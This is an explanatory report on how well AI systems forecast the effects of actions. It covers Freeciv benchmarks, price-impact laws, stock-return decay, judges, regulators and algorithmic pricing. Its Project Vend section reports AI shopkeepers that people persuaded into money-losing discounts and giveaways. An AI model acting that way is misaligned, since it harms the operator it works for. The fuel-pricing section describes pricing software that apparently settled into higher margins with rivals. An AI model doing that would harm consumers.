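The 71% forecast is correct for an outsider who doesn't know the costs and hears that the chain has raised its prices, but wrong for a manager who is considering a price rise without knowing next month's costs. If a contest scores the question only in months when the chain happens to raise prices, a forecaster who says 71% will get a better Brier score than one who says 44%. An ordinary contest can therefore reward the answer that would mislead the manager.

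The forecaster can correct the mistake by considering rising and steady costs separately, as the second calculation did. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten relays a suggestion that AI systems could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but take an AI system little computation. The method works if the list of variables includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome. It can fail if the list omits an important cause or includes a consequence of the action, such as the number of shoppers who leave after a price rise.

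FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, proposes in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* to avoid the problem by asking only about decisions that one person will make soon, that will be hard to reverse, and for which the forecaster has the full context. If the forecaster already knows everything the decision-maker knows, it learns nothing more about the world from the decision, so whatever follows is more likely to be the decision's effect. A grocery chain could meet these conditions for its own prices by giving the system all its internal data, but it couldn't meet them when asking what would follow from a rival's merger.

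### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions. Researchers at the Institute expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap or whether it remains.

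Lee and colleagues can test causal forecasts directly because Freeciv lets them save a game, change one thing and play on. In small trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They then scored the forecasts each model made before and after learning of the change against what happened in the altered game. All nine models improved on average, by between 0.013 and 0.062.

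In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a meaningless condition. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. Learning about a change can therefore improve a forecast and still leave it very inaccurate. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, not as a full test.

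*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger test that also uses Freeciv. It covers 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering one civilisation's attitude to another. The researchers continue each saved game with and without the change, and measure the effect as the difference between the two outcomes. They also make a matched placebo change that should have little or no effect.

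They score the predicted size of effects with a measure they call capture:

capture = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the real effects).

If a change adds 100 gold to a treasury and the model predicts 160, capture is 1 − 60/100 = 0.4. If it predicts 250, capture is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5. A model that always predicts no effect scores 0. The table shows results for four of the eleven models in the main setting. A simple baseline, such as extending past trends or guessing the direction, scores 0 in every column.

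| Forecaster | Passive forecasts of quantities | Direction of effects | Size of effects (capture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

All eleven models beat the baseline on passive forecasts of quantities, and ten predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But all eleven would have been more accurate on the size of effects had they always predicted no effect. They tended to change their forecasts too much, and most changed them about as much after a placebo as after a real change. GPT-4 had also exaggerated effects in the survey experiments, but a single correction removed much of that error. In Freeciv the models exaggerated some effects and understated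 others, so shrinking every prediction wouldn't correct the errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved from −0.60 to 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from other worlds. Much of its failure therefore came from not knowing how this world worked. A company can't get a comparable manual for its rivals or a government, though records of past cases may partly replace one.

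These results are much worse than GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of treatment effects in economics, which had nearly half the squared error removed relative to always predicting zero. Astra is a newer model, and Li and colleagues didn't test it. The economics studies also averaged results over many people, in situations similar to those in published research. A Freeciv outcome depends on how a few civilisations react to one another, and the researchers had modified the game. A price war between two supermarkets is more like the game because each supermarket reacts to the other, but models' training data contains far more about supermarkets.

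Freeciv's civilisations follow programmed rules and don't try to guess what the forecaster expects. Li and colleagues report that models' overall scores correlate with their results in real forecasting contests at 0.79 to 0.95. Each correlation covers only four to six models, and the overall score includes passive forecasts, so the correlations don't show that the causal part of the score carries over to real life.

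The researchers also had four models advise another AI system playing the game. Compared with having the player review its own plans, advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by 1.3 and 1.4 points, while advice from Kimi K3, the best of the four at passive forecasting, lowered it by 0.7. These results are consistent with the idea that good advice depends on understanding the effects of actions, but four advisers are too few to establish this.

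### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans and especially teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

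The evidence up to October 2026 does not refute the prediction. On ForecastBench, AI systems roughly match superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, but many of the questions concern share prices or economic statistics instead of geopolitics. In the Metaculus Cup, AI systems competed mainly against individuals, and the result depended partly on luck. Neither contest tested current AI systems against trained teams that could use ordinary software.

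AI systems have also made money on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is hard to explain by luck alone, though people hear about winners more often than losers. But a program can profit by finding hundreds of badly priced bets faster than other traders, without being more accurate than a trained team that has time to study each question.

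Their reason for the prediction is easier to test than the prediction itself. If market forecasts were already as accurate as the available information allows, adding a language model's forecasts could not improve them. Both *AIA Forecaster* and Tiwari and colleagues found that it did, so the market and crowd forecasts still contained some avoidable error. The 3.35% improvement that Tiwari and colleagues measured is small, but they used models that were far from the best available, so their result does not show how much more accurate the forecasts could become.

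Parity today can't confirm the prediction, because it has no end date and a clear AI lead could still refute it later. The superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 will be a better test than the 2024 forecasts, especially if the Institute reports geopolitical questions separately and lets the human forecasters work in teams.

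## How markets and officials have responded in practice

Traders, judges and regulators act with money or legal authority at stake, while people in experiments and forecasting contests usually have little to lose. Some traders and officials also leave detailed records of how they respond.

### How prices respond to a large order

Suppose the grocery chain's pension fund uses an AI system to buy shares in another company. A large order pushes the price up while the fund is still buying, so the system needs to predict this reaction before it starts. Traders usually split such an order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. On average, the price moves by about

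Y × daily volatility × √(size of the order / total daily volume),

where daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price move and Y is a constant, usually between about 0.5 and 1. This is the square-root law of price impact.

If the share price typically moves 2% in a day, and the order is 1% of the day's trading and Y is 1, then the average impact is 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, by 0.4%. The price rises gradually as the fund buys, so if it buys at a steady pace, its average extra cost is two-thirds of the final move, since the average of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3. On a $500,000 order, that comes to about $670.

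The law surprised economists because a standard model by Albert Kyle predicts that doubling an order doubles its impact. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, add that the impact hardly depends on how many pieces the trader splits the order into or how long the trading takes. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law holds only for orders that are a small part of total volume and that traders carry out neither very quickly nor very slowly.

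The largest test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which tracked every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Most earlier studies used the private records of particular investment firms, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 if impact grows with the square root of order size and 1 if it grows in proportion. Across 2,299 data points, each covering one stock in one of two periods, the exponent averaged 0.489 and typically varied by 0.071. Simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly gave the same average and a typical variation of 0.062, so limited data could explain nearly all the differences between stocks. The constant Y averaged 0.842, which would reduce the impact in the pension fund example to about 0.17%.

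Sato and Kanazawa excluded days when the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers took effect. Their result is therefore strong evidence about ordinary trading but not about panics, when a wrong forecast would do the most harm.

Other researchers have found the square-root law without knowing who placed each order. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) grouped anonymous trades into artificial metaorders and found the same pattern for a European share-index future and several Paris stocks. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) did something similar for Apple shares over 178 trading days and estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This is weak additional evidence because it comes from one independent researcher and one stock, but the interval excludes proportional impact, which would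 have an exponent of 1.

Maitrier and colleagues used the Tokyo data to ask why prices respond this way. Many economic theories hold that prices move because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. If so, orders from well-informed traders should affect prices differently from other orders. Maitrier and colleagues randomly reassigned trades among traders, and the metaorders they built from the result followed the same law as the real ones. They conclude that the response is essentially mechanical, depending on the flow of orders and hardly at all on the information behind them. A forecaster can therefore predict the average response without working out what traders believe.

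### How widely single orders scatter

The law is a poor guide to how the price will move during any one order, because other people's trades and the day's news usually move it much more. If the pension fund takes a whole day to buy and the price typically moves 2% for other reasons, an average impact of 0.2% raises the chance of a price increase from 50% to only about 54%.

*Impact is not just volatility* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an investor who accounts for 1% of market volume moves the price by about 5% of volatility, which explains about 0.25% (0.05²) of the variance in prices. *Order flow and price formation*, a 2021 review, also reports that the R² of impact models is typically very small, and describes some deviations from the square-root form.

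A low R² matters little to a fund that trades constantly, because the other price moves average out. But the fund needs a lot of data to measure its own impact. With a typical scatter of 2%, it would take about 400 similar orders to reduce the standard error of the average to 2%/√400 = 0.1%, barely enough to distinguish an impact of 0.2% from zero. To estimate that impact to within a tenth of its size, the fund would need about 38,000 orders. A company that makes one large purchase will learn almost nothing about its impact from the price move that follows.

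### What happens to a profitable pattern after publication

The square-root law has persisted even though investors know about it and use it to plan their trading. A pattern that predicts which shares will rise is less likely to last, because anyone who learns of it can buy those shares early and push up their price.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 patterns that 80 academic papers had reported as predicting stock returns. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The average return was 0.582% a month during the periods the original papers covered, and 58% lower after publication.

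Adaptation by traders is one possible reason for the fall in returns, and statistical overfitting is another. Researchers who test many patterns will find some that worked in the past only by luck, and returns from those patterns would fall even if nobody read the papers.

To separate the two explanations, McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of each paper's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. Luck should already have run out in those months, but most traders wouldn't yet have heard of the pattern. Their main regression is

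Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁ · (after the data end, before publication) + β₂ · (after publication) + error,

where Rᵢₜ is the return of pattern i in month t and αᵢ is that pattern's usual return. Each bracket equals 1 in the months it describes and 0 otherwise. They estimated β₁ at −0.150 percentage points a month, or 26% of the original return, and β₂ at −0.337 points, or 58%.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, since some traders may have seen early drafts and begun to use the pattern before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are their lowest estimate of the effect of publication. Other evidence also suggests that traders adapted. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against the shares with low predicted returns. Returns stayed higher for shares that were costly or risky to trade, which would discourage people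 from exploiting the pattern. The fall was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff compared patterns within the same month, so a general decline in returns over time doesn't explain it.

The speed of the decline supports them too. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) points out that returns inflated by luck should drop within months of the end of the original data. Returns fell more slowly than that, by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. The paper attributes 38 of those 50 percentage points to a real fall in expected returns.

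But a real fall in returns doesn't have to be a reaction to academic papers. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for any that predicted returns in the same periods as the published patterns. After those periods, the selected ratios kept 51% of their original returns, compared with 53% for the published patterns. If publication caused most of the decline, the ratios found by a blind search should have held up better.

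This weakens the case that publication was the cause but doesn't refute it. Many of the ratios captured the same ideas as published papers, such as avoiding firms that invest heavily, so traders who read the papers could have eroded the returns from both. Traders could also have found the ratios themselves as computers and data became cheaper. In that case the market adapted, but not in response to the researchers.

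Trading patterns now earn very little in the shares that large investors can easily trade. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) finds that, before trading costs, the median pattern earned about 0.48% a month across all shares up to 2005, but only about 0.07% a month in large companies' shares since then. The two figures cover different shares as well as different periods, so adaptation accounts for only part of the difference. An AI system that discovers a pattern should expect it to earn less than past data suggest, even if the system never tells anyone about it.

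### Predicting judges

Judges publish their decisions and the reasons for them, which gives forecasters an unusually good record. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a model that predicts whether the US Supreme Court will affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. They predicted each year's decisions from 1816 to 2015 after training the model only on earlier years. Its inputs included the legal issue, the lower court and how often each justice had voted to reverse. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data.

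The model predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly. The Court affirmed in 16,718 of the 28,009 cases, so always guessing "affirm" would have been right 59.7% of the time. The model also predicted 71.9% of individual justices' votes correctly. Giving the same answer for every vote would have been right at most 62% of the time, however recusals and other unusual votes were counted.

The Court's behavior has changed over two centuries, so predicting from its recent decisions can be more accurate than making the same guess every time. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model was only about 5% more accurate than a simple rule that Katz and colleagues had tuned with hindsight. The comparison is demanding because a real forecaster couldn't have tuned the rule that way, but it shows that most of the model's accuracy came from regularities that a very simple method could also use.

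Language models can read the facts of a case, which Katz and colleagues' model could not, but early results were poor. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) collected 10,000 answers from each of three models on cases that had divided the judges. GPT-4o agreed with the court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a description of the judge. They chose 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. For each opinion's author, a language model first rated the justice's earlier opinions on 14 questions of legal philosophy, such as whether law depends on morality. Ten models then received the facts, the legal question and the justice's average ratings, but no name, and predicted that justice's answer.

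A model without the ratings has to give the same answer for both authors, so it scores exactly 50%. With the ratings, the models scored between 52% and 71%, and 62% on average. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right for 89% of the majority authors but only 53% of the dissenters. The ratings help, but the models still tend to predict that a justice will be on the winning side.

All the cases had ended by June 2025, so these were not true forecasts. When the models had no ratings, they chose the majority's answer 91% of the time. Better legal reasoning might explain part of this, but the models may also have remembered the outcomes, since Supreme Court decisions attract a lot of commentary. A test on pending cases would settle the question.

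### Central banks and the United Nations

A high accuracy score is even less impressive when officials usually make the same decision. The US Federal Reserve held 16 scheduled interest-rate meetings in 2024 and 2025, and left rates unchanged at ten of them. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right 63% of the time. Predicting that the Fed would repeat its last decision, whether that was a cut or no change, would have been right 13 times, or 81%.

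A model that got the direction right at 80% of those meetings would therefore have added nothing to the simple rule. The rule was wrong at three meetings, the two at which cuts began and the one at which they paused. Companies most want to know about such turning points, but there are too few of them for a model's record on them to be much evidence of skill.

Predicting votes in the UN Security Council poses the same problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) mentions UNBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes this task. Most resolutions that pass do so unanimously. If two-thirds of them passed with all 15 members in favour and the rest passed with three abstentions, always predicting "yes" would be right for 14 votes out of 15 on average, or 93%. A useful model would have to identify the abstentions, so its accuracy on those votes matters much more than its overall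 score.

### First responses to something new

Someone forecasting a Supreme Court case knows that there will be a decision, roughly when it will come and what the main options are, and can study hundreds of the justices' earlier decisions. When a company does something new, a forecaster has to predict whether any official will react, which one, when and how. That official may not have decided what the law requires, and may be waiting to see how the public responds.

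The Supreme Court is also harder to predict when the question includes whether it will hear a case at all. It receives thousands of petitions a year and issues only 70 to 90 opinions. The 70.2% accuracy that Katz and colleagues report applies to cases the Court had agreed to hear, and a company that has just lost in a lower court can't assume the Court will hear its case.

Li and colleagues tested models on officials' decisions in the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended. At each of 11 moments in the first days of the war, they gave the models only the news available by then. The models' answers to 42 questions were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving several governments. The models tended to expect rapid containment at first, then moved towards expecting a longer conflict as events unfolded.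 Li and colleagues present this as a case study, not a forecasting benchmark, so it doesn't establish how far the models would beat a simple guess.

The dispute over RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows how a first response can develop. Critics objected that the software used competing landlords' private data and so helped them raise rents together.

| Date | Action |
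|---|---|
| 2017 | The US Justice Department reviews RealPage's purchase of a competing rent-setting product and lets it proceed |
| October 2022 | ProPublica, a news organisation, publishes an investigation of the software |
| November 2023 | The attorney general of Washington, DC, sues RealPage and several landlords |
| August 2024 | The Justice Department and eight states sue RealPage |
| January 2025 | The Justice Department adds six large landlords to its lawsuit |
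| October 2025 | New York State bans landlords from using software of this kind to set rents |
| November 2025 | The Justice Department proposes a settlement that restricts RealPage's use of competitors' private data, without an admission of wrongdoing |

A forecaster in 2021 would have found little sign of this in the record. Federal officials had already looked at the company and let it grow. The federal lawsuit came twenty-two months after ProPublica's article, so a forecaster who expected one within a year would have correctly predicted the lawsuit but not its timing.

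Predicting that someone will act can be easier than predicting who will. Suppose each of 50 state attorneys general has a 2% chance of suing a company in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one sues is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%. In practice they watch and join one another, so the company is more likely to face either no lawsuits or several at once than this calculation implies. The grocery chain could use such an estimate to judge whether a pricing scheme was legally risky, but it would need a good reason to assume 2% rather than 0.5%, because 0.5% would lower the result to 22%.

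### Pricing software and its rivals

German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, which provides a rare view of how competitors respond to automated pricing. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used the station reports to study its effects.

Nobody had recorded which stations used the software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopted the software might also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the economists based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which is less likely to reflect local conditions.

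"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market" found that adopting pricing software raised profit margins by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

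The first station owner to install the software could therefore have run a careful trial, found no benefit and drawn the wrong conclusion about what would happen once the rival installed it too. The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable because the other station would quickly match the lower price. This is plausible, but the economists couldn't inspect the software to check. Their results show that automated rivals can settle into a regular and profitable pattern, but not that either program could have predicted it.

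### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems.

The AI shopkeeper lost money, partly because it misjudged its customers. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days. It charged $3 for a soft drink that staff could take from a nearby fridge for free. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of drinks that cost about $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Staff also persuaded it to stock metal cubes, which it sold at a loss.

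Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the business mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk the AI into bad deals. The same month, the Wall Street Journal described a similar machine in its own newsroom. Reporters had persuaded it to give away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

These failures are weak evidence about what current models can predict, because the shops were tiny, the models are now old, and many customers were trying to trick them. Developers also train models to be helpful, so a model might foresee that a discount will lose money and grant it anyway. But the failures illustrate a problem that surveys and simulated customers can miss. Once people discovered that the shopkeeper would give in to persuasion, they had a reason to invent stories, and its past sales to honest customers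 became a poor guide to interpreting later requests.

### What the records leave out

In all these records, people chose when to act. An investor often buys because they expect the price to rise, so some of the rise after a purchase would have happened without it. Bucci and colleagues think this part of the rise is usually small for investors who hold shares for weeks or months, because what they know should take longer to affect the price than they take to finish buying. It could be much larger for a trader who acts on news that others will hear within minutes.

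Companies also choose when to act. If they raise prices only when they expect officials to tolerate it, the record will show few official responses. An AI system that learned from this record might predict that price rises are safe and then try one that a cautious manager would have avoided.

Comparison cases are also scarce. The Tokyo stock market has thousands of stocks and millions of orders to compare, but RealPage is a single case, and nobody can observe what federal officials would have done if ProPublica had never published its article. Researchers could compare RealPage with other software companies, but those companies may have changed their behaviour after seeing what happened to RealPage.

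Failures often go unreported. Suppose 100 firms try AI systems that predict their rivals' prices. Ten succeed and all announce it, while only five of the 90 failures become public. Someone relying on public reports would see ten successes in 15 attempts, a rate of 67%, when the true rate is 10%. The public record also omits inquiries that regulators close without disclosing, so a forecaster will wrongly count those as cases in which officials didn't react.
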